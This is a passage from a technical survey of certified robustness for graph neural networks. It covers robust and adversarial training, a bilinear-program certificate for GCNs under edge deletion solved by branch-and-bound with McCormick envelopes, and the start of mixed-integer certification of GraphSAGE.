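Once every worst-case margin of the training nodes is at least $M$, the penalty disappears and training continues as usual.

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested both losses on Citeseer against an attacker who could only delete edges. They trained with a local budget of $d - 1$ ($s = 10$), and the gain was largest at that strength, with about 13% more certified nodes. The F1 score was 0.70 with ordinary training, 0.72 with robust cross-entropy and 0.73 with the hinge penalty. Robust cross-entropy certified more nodes than the hinge penalty. Training at $s = 6$ gave the same F1 scores but less robustness overall.

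### Less favourable results in later tests

The immunization paper repeated the comparison with an attacker who could also add edges, at $s = 5$. It included a sample of 3,069 posts from the discussion site Reddit. The table gives the share of certified nodes:

| Graph | Ordinary training | Hinge penalty | Robust cross-entropy | Ordinary training, 1% of node pairs protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
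| Citeseer | 48.1% | 52.5% | 54.4% | 63.4% |
| Cora-ML | 13.1% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 26.4% |
| Reddit | 27.3% | 37.5% | 38.3% | 39.8% |

Robust training helped on Reddit but had almost no effect on Cora-ML. It also did not reproduce the accuracy gain from 2019. In the paper's deletion-only tests on Citeseer, accuracy was 74.5% with ordinary training, compared with 71.9% with the hinge penalty and 73.6% with robust cross-entropy. Robust training also lowered accuracy on the other two graphs.

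Tao and colleagues' 2023 results are even worse for Cora-ML. Under the attack built from worst-case graphs, the ordinary classifier kept 74.4% accuracy, but the two robustly trained ones only 51.6% and 46.2%. Robust training did improve accuracy under this attack on Citeseer and Reddit. Against Metattack, a separate attack that changed 20% of the edges, training with either loss reduced accuracy on all three graphs. The losses cover only the labelled nodes, 20 per class in the original experiments, which may be a weakness. Bojchevski and Günnemann had already proposed including the unlabelled nodes, as Zügner and Günnemann did when training with their feature certificate.

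The last column of the table shows a different approach, which leaves the classifier unchanged and makes selected fragile edges fixed. The algorithm uses the gradient to estimate how much protecting each pair would raise the worst-case margins, and picks pairs one at a time. This approach keeps the original accuracy, and on every graph it certified more nodes than training with either loss. But protecting 1% of all node pairs on Cora-ML means protecting about 79,000 pairs, ten times the number of links. The defender would have to guarantee that nearly all of these pairs never become linked.

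Protecting whole nodes may be more practical. Tao and colleagues found that protecting every connection of 28 nodes on Cora-ML made 420 more nodes robust. Protecting 5% of the nodes raised the share of nodes certified as robust by 79% to 294%, depending on the graph. Whether a defender can protect any connections depends on the application. A bank might verify the links of a few important customers, but researchers in a citation graph can cite whomever they like.

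### Adversarial training with learned weights

Adversarial training replaces the exact worst case with the best attack that a search can find. It works for networks that have no exact certificate, but the attacks used in training may be weaker than the real worst case. Earlier studies often combined it with self-training, in which a first network labels the unlabelled nodes and a second network learns from those labels as well. When Gosch and colleagues separated the two on Cora, most of the gain in robustness came from self-training, and adversarial training alone sometimes made the GCN less robust.

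Gosch and colleagues therefore tested only on nodes that were not in the training graph. The 2019 certificate training did not use self-training, but its test nodes were in the training graph, so its results do not show whether the gains would carry over to new nodes.

Gosch and colleagues also changed the propagation step. APPNP, the approximate form of PPNP, gives nodes $k$ steps away a fixed weight proportional to $\alpha^k$. A related network called GPRGNN learns these weights instead:

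$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k \hat A^k H\Bigr).$$

During adversarial training, it can therefore adjust how much it relies on near and distant nodes. LR-BCD, the attack developed for this training, respects both local and global budgets. It goes through the edge changes from the most damaging down and skips those for which a budget has run out. In the Citeseer results below, the attacker could change up to half of each node's edges and 25% of the edges overall. The last column gives the share of nodes that are correctly classified and certified against five deletions.

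| Network | Training | Accuracy, clean graph | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy, five deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | ordinary | 72.0% | 45.3% | 4.8% |
| GCN | adversarial | 71.8% | 56.2% | 17.9% |
| APPNP | ordinary | 72.2% | 48.3% | 36.4% |
| APPNP | adversarial | 71.2% | 56.4% | 48.9% |
| GPRGNN | ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% | 46.1% |
| GPRGNN | adversarial | 73.7% | 70.1% | 69.8% |

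Under attack, adversarial training recovered about eight points of accuracy with fixed PageRank weights and 19 with the learned weights of GPRGNN, with almost no loss of accuracy on the clean graph for GPRGNN. These are averages over three random splits, and some standard errors are several points, but GPRGNN's advantage is much larger than these errors.

Part of such an advantage could come from ignoring the graph. On a social network of 34 karate club members, GPRGNN learned to ignore the edges almost completely when the training attack had only a global budget. When local budgets were added, it became robust while still using the edges.

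The certified accuracies in the table come from random sampling, which certifies the majority vote among predictions on many randomly altered graphs. The PageRank certificate cannot replace it here, because learned weights no longer correspond to a random walk with a constant restart probability, and GPRGNN also uses symmetric normalisation, which π-PPNP omits.

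## Writing edge deletion in a GCN as a bilinear program

The PageRank certificates do not apply to a GCN because its hidden values depend on the edges. Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, gave the first certificate for a GCN whose edges can change. They wrote the certification problem as a bilinear program and used branch-and-bound to bound its optimum.

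### An attack that has already happened

Whereas Bojchevski and Günnemann start from a clean graph and ask what an attacker could do to it, Zügner and Günnemann start from the graph the defender observes, which may already contain edges an attacker inserted. The defender doesn't know which edges those are, but assumes there are at most $q$ of them at any node and at most $Q$ in total. The clean graph is then one of the graphs the defender can reach by deleting edges within these budgets. If the predicted class is the same on all of them, the inserted edges cannot have changed it.

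For an undirected graph with observed adjacency matrix $A$, the permitted set contains every symmetric 0–1 matrix $\tilde A$ with

$$\tilde A_{ij}\le A_{ij},\qquad \sum_j (A_{ij}-\tilde A_{ij})\le q \ \text{ for every node } i,\qquad \sum_{i<j}(A_{ij}-\tilde A_{ij})\le Q.$$

The fragile edges are exactly those already in the graph. The same proof covers an attacker who has not yet acted and can only delete edges, which is how Günnemann's textbook chapter describes the method.

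The certificate does not cover edges that the attacker has removed. Suppose a fraudster links an account to a respectable one and cuts its link to an accomplice. The clean graph then contains an edge that the observed graph lacks, so deleting edges from the observed graph cannot recover the clean one.

The network's weights are fixed throughout. In node classification, the graph used for training is often also used for prediction, so Günnemann considers poisoning the more natural scenario there. If the network was trained on the tampered graph, the certificate shows only that the same weights would give the node the same class on the clean graph, not that a network trained on the clean graph would predict that class.

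Allowing only deletions keeps the problem small. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, point out that in a network with $L$ rounds of message passing, a prediction depends only on nodes within $L$ steps of the target, and that deletions can only shrink this neighbourhood. If the attacker could also add edges, any two of the roughly 3,000 nodes in a typical test graph could become neighbours. Each row of the message-passing matrix $\hat A$ would then have thousands of unknown entries, instead of an average of about seven in Cora-ML.

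In a two-layer GCN, the features of a node three steps from the target don't affect the target's prediction, but deleting an edge between that node and one two steps away can. The deletion lowers the closer node's degree, which the GCN uses to rescale features.

### A GCN small enough to check by hand

Take an undirected graph with four nodes and the edges t–u, t–v, u–v and u–w. Leaving out self-loops, the degrees are 2 for t, 3 for u, 2 for v and 1 for w. The GCN has two layers and a single hidden unit. Multiplying the features by the first weight matrix gives the numbers $p = (1,\,2,\,1,\,-3)$ for t, u, v and w. The hidden value of node $i$ and the margin of the target t are

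$$h_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_j \hat A_{ij}\,p_j\Bigr),\qquad m=\sum_i \hat A_{ti}\,h_i-0.5,$$

where −0.5 is the difference between the two classes' bias terms. With $q=1$ and $Q=2$, there are six permitted graphs:

| Deleted edges | Weights t gives to t, u, v | Hidden values of t, u, v | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.289, 0.333 | 1.244, 0.017, 1.244 | 0.334 |
| t–u | 0.5, 0, 0.408 | 0.908, 0, 1.408 | 0.529 |
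| t–v | 0.5, 0.354, 0 | 1.207, 0.146, 1.207 | 0.155 |
| u–v | 0.333, 0.333, 0.408 | 1.408, 0, 0.908 | 0.340 |
| u–w | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.333, 1.333, 1.333 | 0.833 |
| t–v and u–w | 0.5, 0.408, 0 | 1.316, 1.483, 1.316 | 0.764 |

The worst-case margin is 0.155, so the prediction is robust. Deleting u–w changes the margin more than any other single deletion, even though it isn't one of t's own edges. The deletion removes a neighbour of u with a strongly negative value, which raises u's hidden value from almost zero to 1.333.

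### Why fractional edges are not enough

The usual relaxation, which lets each edge take any value between 0 and 1, is not enough for a GCN. The network divides by square roots of node degrees, which depend on the edges, and the result is not a convex function of the edges.

An entry of $\hat A$ is neither convex nor concave in the edges, as two small cases show. If two nodes have only each other as neighbours and their edge has strength $a$, its entry in $\hat A$ is $a/(1+a)$. This is 0 at $a=0$ and 0.5 at $a=1$, but 0.333 at $a=0.5$, which is above the halfway value of 0.25, so the curve is concave. If that edge stays at full strength and one of the nodes gains a second edge of strength $b$, the entry of the original edge becomes $1/\sqrt{2(2+b)}$. This is convex and falls from 0.5 at $b=0$ to 0.408 at $b=1$. A solver that goes downhill can therefore get stuck far from the minimum.

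Other certificates avoid part of the problem by changing the normalisation. Jin, Shi and colleagues warn in *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* that treating the rescaling as a generic nonlinear function gives loose certificates. They divide each row by the node's own degree, as π-PPNP does, and report no significant difference in performance. Without bias terms, they can then move the degree outside the ReLU because it is a positive factor. Under the GCN's symmetric normalisation, the neighbours' degrees would still be inside.

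### Making the message-passing matrix the unknown

Zügner and Günnemann keep the symmetric rule but optimise over the real-valued entries of $\hat A$ instead of the edges. The budgets and the rescaling imply constraints on single entries, on rows and on the whole matrix, which they require $\hat A$ to satisfy.

The bound on a single entry uses the fact that deletions never raise a degree. Let $\tilde d_i$ be the observed degree of node $i$, counting the self-loop. If the edge between $i$ and $j$ is gone, the entry is 0. If the edge survives, the entry is largest when both endpoints have lost as many other edges as the local budget allows. So for every observed edge

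$$0\;\le\;\hat A_{ij}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{(\tilde d_i-q)(\tilde d_j-q)}}.$$

The degrees of t and u are 2 and 3, or 3 and 4 with self-loops, so the observed entry for t–u is $1/\sqrt{12}=0.289$. If each endpoint loses one other edge, the entry rises to $1/\sqrt{6}=0.408$, so the range is 0 to 0.408. With a global budget of one, only one endpoint could lose another edge, and the maximum would be 0.354.

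The formula needs care at nodes with few edges, where $\tilde d_i-q$ can be zero or negative. If an edge survives, each endpoint still has that edge and its self-loop, so neither factor can be less than 2 and no off-diagonal entry can exceed one half. Each diagonal entry is at least $1/\tilde d_i$ and at most $1/(\tilde d_i-q)$, or at most 1 if the node can lose all its edges.

An interval contains many values that no graph produces. For example, the entry for t–u can only be 0, 0.289, 0.333, 0.354 or 0.408. The ends of an interval may also require deletions that are not allowed together. The formula gives a maximum of 0.5 for t–v, but reaching it would require deleting both t–u and u–v, and u may lose only one edge.

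If these ranges were the only constraints, t's off-diagonal entries could all be zero at once, as though t had lost every neighbour. The margin could then fall to $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13-0.5=-0.389$, and the certificate would fail.

Constraints on rows prevent this. Many valid inequalities follow from the local budget, and a simple one limits the sum of a row. Suppose node $i$ loses exactly $k$ edges. Its diagonal entry is then $1/(\tilde d_i-k)$, and its remaining neighbours contribute least if they are the ones with the highest degrees and lose nothing themselves. Taking the lowest total over all possible $k$ gives

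$$\sum_j\hat A_{ij}\;\ge\;\min_{0\le k\le q}\left[\frac{1}{\tilde d_i-k}+\frac{S_k}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i-k}}\right],$$

where $S_k$ is the sum of the $\tilde d_i-1-k$ smallest values of $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_j}$ among the neighbours of $i$. If $q$ exceeds the number of neighbours, $k$ stops at that number.

For node t, $k=0$ gives $0.333+0.289+0.333=0.955$. With $k=1$, t keeps u and loses v, which gives $0.5+0.354=0.854$. The row sum is therefore at least 0.854. The same argument with the neighbours' degrees as low as possible gives an upper limit of 1.075. Both limits are exact here, because deleting t–v reaches the lower one and deleting u–v the upper.

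The global budget is harder to express, because $\hat A$ has no entry that counts deletions. But a surviving edge never has an entry below its observed value, since degrees cannot rise. An entry that has fallen therefore belongs to a deleted edge. Writing $\hat A^{\text{obs}}$ for the observed matrix, one valid constraint is

$$\sum_{\substack{i<j\\A_{ij}=1}}\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\hat A_{ij}}{\hat A^{\text{obs}}_{ij}}\right)\;\le\; Q.$$

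On a real graph, each deleted edge contributes 1 and each surviving edge contributes 0, so the sum is the number of deletions. The maximum can be written as linear inequalities with one extra variable per edge. As in the PageRank relaxation, fractional solutions can delete part of an edge, which is impossible in a real graph, and an entry at half its observed value counts as only half a deletion.

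### Straight lines around the ReLU

The hidden layer remains nonlinear even with $\hat A$ as the unknown. Zügner and Günnemann handle the activation functions with a linear relaxation, as in their feature certificate of 2019. Let $z$ be the input of a hidden unit and suppose it always lies between $l$ and $r$. If $l\ge0$, the output equals $z$, and if $r\le0$, it is 0. Both cases are already linear. If the input can have either sign, the output $h$ only has to satisfy

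$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le\frac{r\,(z-l)}{r-l}.$$

The three lines enclose a triangle whose two lower sides are the ReLU itself and whose upper side joins the ReLU's values at the ends of the range. The triangle is the convex hull of the curve, the smallest convex region that contains it, so no linear constraints on a single unit can be tighter for the same $l$ and $r$.

The limits $l$ and $r$ must hold on every permitted graph. In the first layer they are quick to compute, because the features are constant and the input $\sum_j\hat A_{ij}p_j$ is linear in $\hat A$. Minimising and maximising this input under the constraints on $\hat A$ gives valid limits.

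At node u, tightening these limits substantially reduces the range of outputs the triangle allows. The input to u ranges from −0.225 to 1.483 on the six real graphs. The ranges of single entries alone give −0.725 to 1.483, and adding the row constraint raises the lower limit to −0.383. On the observed graph, the input and the true output are both 0.017. At that input, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.498 with the looser limits and 0.318 with the tighter ones.

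The effect of this slack depends on the sign of the weight that follows. In the example, a larger hidden value raises the margin, so the minimum is at the lowest output allowed for a given input. This is the true ReLU output, so relaxing the ReLU does not loosen the bound. If the unit counted in favour of the rival class, the minimum would be on the upper side of the triangle, and the bound would greatly overstate how harmful u is.

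### Where the products come from

The first layer multiplies $\hat A$ by constants, but the second layer multiplies it by the hidden values, which depend on $\hat A$ as well. Let $w_k$ be the weight of hidden unit $k$ for the predicted class minus its weight for the rival class, and let $H_{ik}$ be the value of unit $k$ at node $i$. Combining the units into one number per node, $g_i=\sum_k w_kH_{ik}$, gives the margin

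$$m=\sum_i\hat A_{ti}\,g_i+\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the difference between the bias terms. In π-PPNP, the vector $h$ took the place of $g$ and was constant, so the margin was linear in the PageRank weights. Here each term is a product of two unknowns.

The whole problem is now to minimise this sum over $\hat A$ and $H$, subject to three groups of linear constraints:

- the limits on entries, rows and the whole matrix $\hat A$;
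- the inequalities that tie each hidden value $H_{ik}$ to its input, which is linear in $\hat A$;
- the definition of $g_i$ as a weighted sum of hidden values.

If $x$ is the target's row of $\hat A$ and $z$ is the vector of the numbers $g_i$, the objective is the inner product $\langle x,z\rangle$ plus a constant, so the problem is a bilinear program. The objective needs only one product for each node in the target's row, however many hidden units there are, so the example has three products. A third layer would put products into the constraints too, because the second layer's hidden values would already contain them.

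Zügner and Günnemann call the program jointly constrained because some constraints involve both vectors, as in $x+z\le c$. The entry for t–u appears in $x$ as the weight t gives to u, but it also affects the hidden values of both nodes, so an attacker who changes one factor of a product also changes the other.

Ignoring this link could leave a robust node uncertified. Suppose the attacker could take the weights from one permitted graph and each hidden value from another. The weights after deleting t–v are 0.5, 0.354 and 0. The lowest hidden value of t is 0.908, which requires deleting t–u, and the lowest hidden value of u is 0. These values give a margin of $0.5\times0.908-0.5=-0.046$. No permitted graph allows this combination, because t would lose two edges.

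The link also makes the program harder to solve. If $x$ and $z$ had separate constraints, some optimum would lie at a corner of each permitted region, because the problem is linear in one vector when the other is fixed. With joint constraints, every optimum can lie away from the corners. For instance, if $x$ and $z$ are non-negative numbers with $x+z\le1$, the minimum of $-xz$ is $-\tfrac14$, at $x=z=\tfrac12$, while the value at every corner is 0.

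A simple approach is to replace each product with the linear inequalities of the reformulation-linearisation technique, which Bojchevski and Günnemann used for the global budget. Zügner and Günnemann found that this gives loose approximations in a GCN. For example, $\hat A_{tu}$ lies between 0 and 0.408, and $h_u$ lies between 0 and 1.483. If both are at half their maximum, their product is 0.151, but the inequalities allow any value down to 0. In general, the largest error is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. Branch-and-bound uses the fact that cutting one range in half also halves the largest error on each part.

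The inequalities are exact when one factor is at an endpoint of its range. Hojny and colleagues use this in their mixed-integer encoding, where each product contains a binary edge variable instead of an entry of $\hat A$. They can use a binary variable because their formula sums the neighbours' values with fixed weights, without rescaling by degree.

### Which steps cost precision

Restricting the computation to the target's neighbourhood is exact as long as the degrees of the nodes at its border can still decrease. Writing the second layer as a sum of products is also exact. The approximation comes from replacing the set of achievable message-passing matrices with linear constraints and the ReLU with its triangle relaxation. Both replacements add points to the feasible set that no graph can produce, and linearising the products would add more.

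For the four-node graph, the ReLU costs nothing, so the effect of the constraints on $\hat A$ is visible by itself:

| What the minimisation may choose | Lowest margin of t |
|---|---|
| one of the six permitted graphs | 0.155 |
| any matrix that satisfies the entry, row and global constraints above | 0.043 |
| any matrix that satisfies the entry constraints alone | −0.389 |

The full set of constraints certifies the node, but the bound of 0.043 is less than a third of the true margin. The matrix that gives this bound does not correspond to any graph. Its t–v entry is 0.112, a third of the observed value, which would require a partly deleted edge. Its t–u entry has risen to 0.408, which is possible only if t loses another edge, yet t's diagonal entry is still 0.333, as if no edge had been deleted at t. The global constraint counts these changes as 0.83 of a deletion, so even a budget of $Q=1$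 would not exclude this matrix unless the entry limits were also tighter.

Even an exact solution to the bilinear program would therefore give only a lower bound on the worst-case margin. If the optimum is negative, the matrix that attains it may not correspond to any permitted graph.

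## Solving the bilinear program by branch-and-bound

The remaining task is to minimise a sum of products, each of an entry in the target's row of $\hat A$ and a combination of hidden values. Linear programming cannot handle these products directly, but a solver can replace them with linear inequalities to get a lower bound. It can then improve the bound by splitting the variables' ranges into parts and bounding each part separately.

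As an example with a single product, suppose the margin is $1.2 + xz$, where the weight $x$ lies in $[0,1]$, the hidden score $z$ lies in $[-2,2]$, and a joint constraint requires $x+z\ge 0$. For a given $x$, the margin is lowest when $z=-x$, where it equals $1.2-x^2$. The minimum is therefore 0.2, at $x=1$ and $z=-1$. Because this is positive, the prediction is robust, which the solver has to prove using only linear programs.

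### The McCormick envelope

Let $x$ lie between $x_L$ and $x_U$, and $z$ between $z_L$ and $z_U$. Neither $(x-x_L)(z-z_L)$ nor $(x_U-x)(z_U-z)$ can be negative. As in the reformulation-linearisation technique, multiplying out gives two lower limits on the product:

$$xz\;\ge\;x_L z+z_L x-x_L z_L,\qquad xz\;\ge\;x_U z+z_U x-x_U z_U.$$

The mixed products $(x_U-x)(z-z_L)$ and $(x-x_L)(z_U-z)$ give two upper limits in the same way. The four inequalities form the McCormick envelope. The solver needs only the lower limits to minimise $xz$. It replaces the product with a new variable that must be at least as large as both limits, which makes the problem a linear program.

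In the example, the lower limits are $-2x$ and $z+2x-2$. The linear program lowers $z$ to $-x$, which turns the second limit into $x-2$. The larger of $-2x$ and $x-2$ is smallest at $x=\tfrac23$, where both equal $-\tfrac43$. The lower bound on the margin is therefore $1.2-1.333=-0.133$, which is inconclusive. At this $x$ and $z$, the true product is only −0.444 and the true margin is 0.756.

*Jointly Constrained Bilinear Programming* (Al-Khayyal, 1986) gives the larger of the two linear functions as the convex envelope of a single product on a rectangle, meaning the highest convex function that never exceeds the product. The proof comes from Al-Khayyal's earlier work with James Falk. However, the envelope ignores the constraint $x+z\ge0$, which removes part of the rectangle. Since $x$ is at most 1, this constraint keeps $z$ from falling below −1, but the envelope still uses −2 as the lower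 limit for $z$.

Minimising $z$ under the constraints, which takes one extra linear program, gives the correct limit of −1. With $z$ in $[-1,2]$, the two lower limits become $-x$ and $z+2x-2$, and the bound rises from −0.133 to exactly 0.2. Tightening ranges before splitting them can therefore avoid much of the search.

Bounding each product separately can loosen the relaxation further if the same variable occurs in several products. *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (2015) compares the distance between the upper and lower McCormick limits with the smallest distance any convex relaxation could achieve. It proves that no constant bounds the ratio of these distances as the number of variables grows. This problem does not arise in a two-layer GCN, because each weight in the objective multiplies a different $g_i$. It would arise in a third layer, where the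 same weight would multiply many hidden values.

### Splitting the ranges

The McCormick limits get closer to the true product as the ranges get narrower. Splitting the range of $x$ at 0.5 gives two linear programs:

| Range of $x$ | Lower limits on $xz$ | Solution | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | $-2x$ and $0.5z+2x-1$ | $x=0.286$ | 0.629 |
| 0.5 to 1 | $0.5z-2x+1$ and $z+2x-2$ | $x=0.857$ | 0.057 |

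Every permitted point lies in one of the two parts, so the margin is at least 0.057 everywhere. That certifies the prediction.

Al-Khayyal and Falk's algorithm of 1983 applies this idea to any number of products $x_iz_i$ whose variables share constraints:

1. Replace every product by its lower limits and solve the linear program. Its optimum is a lower bound.
2. Compute the true objective at the solution. Since the solution satisfies all the constraints, this value is an upper bound on the minimum.
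3. Choose a product that the relaxation understates, and split the ranges of both its variables at the solution. This makes four parts.
4. Solve a linear program for each part. Discard parts that contain no permitted point, and parts whose lower bound is above the best upper bound so far.
5. Take the part with the lowest lower bound and repeat from step 3, until the two bounds meet.

In the example, the first solution is $x=\tfrac23$, $z=-\tfrac23$. Splitting both ranges at this point gives lower bounds of 0.756, 0.756, 0.533 and 0.2. The lowest equals the true minimum, so the lower bound is exact after one split, but this split requires solving four linear programs instead of two.

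Al-Khayyal describes a refinement that can lower the upper bound. Before splitting, the algorithm minimises a linear approximation of the objective around the current solution. It then searches the line between the current solution and the new one for the lowest true objective value, and splits there. Starting from $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac23)$, the algorithm reaches $(1,-1)$ directly, which lowers the upper bound from 0.756 to 0.2.

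These small examples make the method look better than it is. A target with ten neighbours has eleven products, counting its self-loop. Halving one range in each product produces $2^{11}=2{,}048$ parts, so an efficient search must leave most of the ranges unsplit. Al-Khayyal's program, running on an early-1980s computer, ran out of memory on problems with more than twenty variables.

### Branching on edges that are present or absent

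Zügner and Günnemann designed their own branch-and-bound scheme for the GCN. They report that it converges faster and produces tighter bounds than the standard scheme. Each iteration solves one linear program, for which efficient solvers exist, and updates both bounds.

The graph structure allows a branching rule that is not available for bilinear programs in general. On any permitted graph, an edge's entry in $\hat A$ is either 0 or at least its observed value. A search can therefore create one branch for each case and exclude the values in between.

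This can do more than speed up convergence. In the four-node GCN of the previous section, the worst-case margin was 0.155, but the minimum of the bilinear program was only 0.043. The matrix that reached 0.043 had an entry of 0.112 for the edge t–v, whose observed value is 0.333. Ordinary splitting always leaves that matrix in one of the parts, so it can never prove more than 0.043. Splitting at the gap removes it:

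| Part | Minimum of the bilinear program |
|---|---|
| all values of the t–v entry | 0.043 |
| t–v deleted, entry equal to 0 | 0.155 |
| t–v kept, entry at least 0.333 | 0.155 |

One split recovers the true worst-case margin to three decimals. Each part is still a bilinear program, which the solver has to bound. Splitting on every edge would mean listing the permitted graphs one by one, so the rule helps only as long as a few splits are enough.

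### Why the search can stop at zero

A certificate depends only on the sign of the minimum, so the search can stop with a certificate as soon as every part has a positive lower bound, even if the bounds are far from the true minimum. In the one-product example, halving the range of $x$ once shows that the minimum lies between 0.057 and 0.465. That whole interval is positive, so there is no need to narrow it further.

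Finding the minimum itself may take infinitely many steps. Suppose the solver keeps halving the part of the $x$ range that ends at 1, where the true minimum lies. After $k$ halvings, the lower bound is

$$1.2-\frac{4}{4-2^{-k}}.$$

This gives −0.133, 0.057, 0.133 and 0.168 for $k=0$ to 3, and 0.1998 for $k=10$. The values converge to 0.2 but never reach it. Splitting at the solution and tightening the range of $z$ each happened to finish at once here, but Al-Khayyal states that for the general problem the algorithm is guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

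Al-Khayyal proved that the algorithm finishes in finitely many steps for one special class, linear complementarity problems, under a condition on their solutions. The task in these problems is to find non-negative vectors $x$ and $z$ such that $z=Mx+q$ for a given matrix $M$ and vector $q$, and at least one of $x_i$ and $z_i$ is zero for every $i$. The GCN program does not have this form.

The sign of the minimum is easier to determine. On a part where the two ranges have widths $w_x$ and $w_z$, the lower limits understate the product by at most $w_xw_z/4$. If the true minimum is 0.2, every part has a positive lower bound once this error is below 0.2. In the example, three halvings of $x$ guarantee this, since the error is then at most $\tfrac18\cdot4/4=0.125$, though one halving was enough. By the same argument, a negative minimum eventually produces a negative upper bound. The search can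 run forever only if the minimum is exactly zero, but it can take a long time if the minimum is close to zero.

### A negative upper bound is not an attack

The search can also stop if the upper bound falls below zero, in which case Zügner and Günnemann record "no decision", because the upper bound is the margin at a point that satisfies the program's constraints but may not correspond to any permitted graph.

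Changing the difference between the bias terms in the four-node GCN from −0.5 to −0.6 produces such a case. Every margin falls by 0.1, but the worst permitted graph still has a margin of 0.055, so the prediction is robust. However, the minimum of the bilinear program is −0.057, and ordinary branch-and-bound ends with a negative upper bound. The extra split on t–v would certify the node, because both parts have a minimum of 0.055.

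To look for a real attack, one can round the solution to a set of deleted edges, check that set against both budgets and run the GCN on the resulting graph. If no rival class gets the highest score, the node remains undecided.

A node is also undecided if the search reaches its time limit with a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound, but more computing time might still certify it. Once the upper bound is negative, more time cannot certify the node unless the program is made tighter.

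### Certified nodes and running time

Zügner and Günnemann compared their method with a standard linear relaxation on Cora-ML at three budgets, written as $(q,Q)$:

| Budget | Deletions allowed at one node | Deletions allowed in total |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 5) | 3 | 5 |
| (5, 10) | 5 | 10 |

Zügner and Günnemann report that branch-and-bound gave significantly tighter lower bounds than the linear relaxation and, in the best case, certified twice as many nodes. The relaxation solves only one linear program, as in the example that ended at −0.133. The extra nodes are those whose first bound was too loose to certify them but became tight enough after splitting. The comparison does not show how many of the remaining nodes are vulnerable.

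The two larger budgets are severe for nodes with few neighbours. At (3, 5), a node with three or fewer neighbours can lose all of them, leaving the GCN to classify it from its own features alone. Such a node is certified only if its predicted class stays the same in that case and all intermediate ones.

On Cora-ML, the search stopped within 50 iterations in about 80% of cases. This figure includes searches that ended without a decision, so it is not the share of nodes certified. The graph has seven classes, so a node needs up to six searches, one for each rival class. At 50 iterations each, six searches require 300 linear programs for one node. The PageRank certificate with local budgets needs 42 policy-iteration runs for all nodes together, although it covers a simpler classifier.

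Zügner and Günnemann also report that changing a single edge can alter the predictions of up to 11% of the nodes. The certificate alone cannot establish this. The 11% is only an upper limit on the vulnerable share unless a harmful deletion exists for each of those nodes.

With a budget of one, though, such deletions are easy to find. If 100 edges can affect a target, running the GCN 100 times, each time with a different edge removed, gives the exact answer. Branch-and-bound becomes useful at larger budgets. Deleting up to five of the 100 edges gives about 79 million graphs to check, and deleting up to ten gives about 19 trillion, before the local budget rules some out.

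### Which training makes a GCN easier to certify

Zügner and Günnemann then used the certificate to compare three ways of training a GCN: ordinary training, adversarial training, and their 2019 method, which trains against changes to node features. They measured the share of certified nodes on Citeseer, PubMed and Cora-ML.

Adversarial training did not seem to help, which according to the paper agrees with a 2018 result by Dai and colleagues. Only the method designed for feature attacks consistently certified more nodes than ordinary training. This is surprising because that method never changes an edge during training.

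The linear program behind the 2019 method has a dual, a maximisation problem in which any permitted solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Zügner and Günnemann could therefore compute a bound at each training step by putting a suitable dual solution into a formula, instead of solving a linear program. Each training step samples 20 nodes, collects everything within two edges of them, computes limits on the hidden values and adjusts the weights to raise the bound.

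Training on the bound from branch-and-bound in the same way would take far more computation. With 20 nodes, six rival classes and 50 iterations per search, a single training step would require solving 6,000 linear programs.

It is unclear why training against feature changes should help with edge changes. One possible reason is that both kinds of attack change the weighted sum a hidden unit receives, so a network that tolerates changes to that sum may do so whatever their cause. The measurement may also favour this method, because the 2019 bound and the 2020 certificate replace the ReLU with the same triangle. Training to raise the 2019 bound may therefore produce hidden units for which the triangle loosens the bound less. Some of the additional certified nodes could then have been robust without this training, but harder to prove robust.

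The failure of adversarial training has more than one possible explanation. The attacks used in training may have been much weaker than the worst case. Dropping edges at random takes less computation but has the same weakness, because a random deletion is rarely the most damaging one. The learning setting may also have contributed. Zügner and Günnemann studied semi-supervised classification, where the test nodes usually belong to the training graph, whereas Gosch and colleagues later succeeded with test nodes that were not in the training graph. The 2020 comparison therefore does not rule out adversarial training as a defence against edge changes.

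### The choice of solver

The number of certified nodes also depends on the software that solves the linear programs. Zügner and Günnemann (2020) warn in the notes to their published code, *Certifiable Robustness of GCN under Structure Perturbations*, that reproducing their results exactly may require CPLEX, a proprietary solver. The open-source alternative, ECOS, is slower and fails on some of the programs, which leads to slightly lower numbers.

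A failed program prevents certification but does not produce a false certificate, provided that the search treats the affected part as unbounded. Rounding errors are a separate risk because solvers work with limited precision. A reported bound of 0.0000001, for example, is too close to zero to count as proof. Readers can check the bound without trusting the solver by taking its dual solution, confirming with exact arithmetic that it satisfies the constraints, and recomputing the bound.

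## Exact solvers and set-based methods for message-passing networks

The bilinear certificate covers edge deletions in a two-layer GCN, and it leaves some nodes undecided however long the search runs. Later methods also handle added edges, changed features and deeper networks, and several are exact. The exact methods apply to networks that, unlike a GCN, don't rescale messages by the degrees of both endpoints.

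### GraphSAGE as a mixed-integer program

Hojny and colleagues certify GraphSAGE, a network in which each node adds up its neighbours' values. One weight matrix multiplies the node's own values and another multiplies the sum:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(W_1^{(k)} h_v^{(k-1)} + W_2^{(k)}\sum_{u\in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}\Bigr).$$

A message-passing neural network is any model in which each node combines its own values with an aggregate of its neighbours' values.

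In GraphSAGE, deleting an edge removes one term from the sum without rescaling the others, as happens in a GCN. Each edge from $u$ to $v$ therefore needs only a variable $a_{uv}$, equal to 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent, and no message-passing matrix has to be approximated. If the attacker can only delete edges, the program for a two-layer network can also omit edges leading out of the target's two-step neighbourhood.

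The formula still contains products of an edge variable $a$ and a hidden value $x$. If $x$ always lies between $l$ and $r$, four inequalities define the product $p=ax$:

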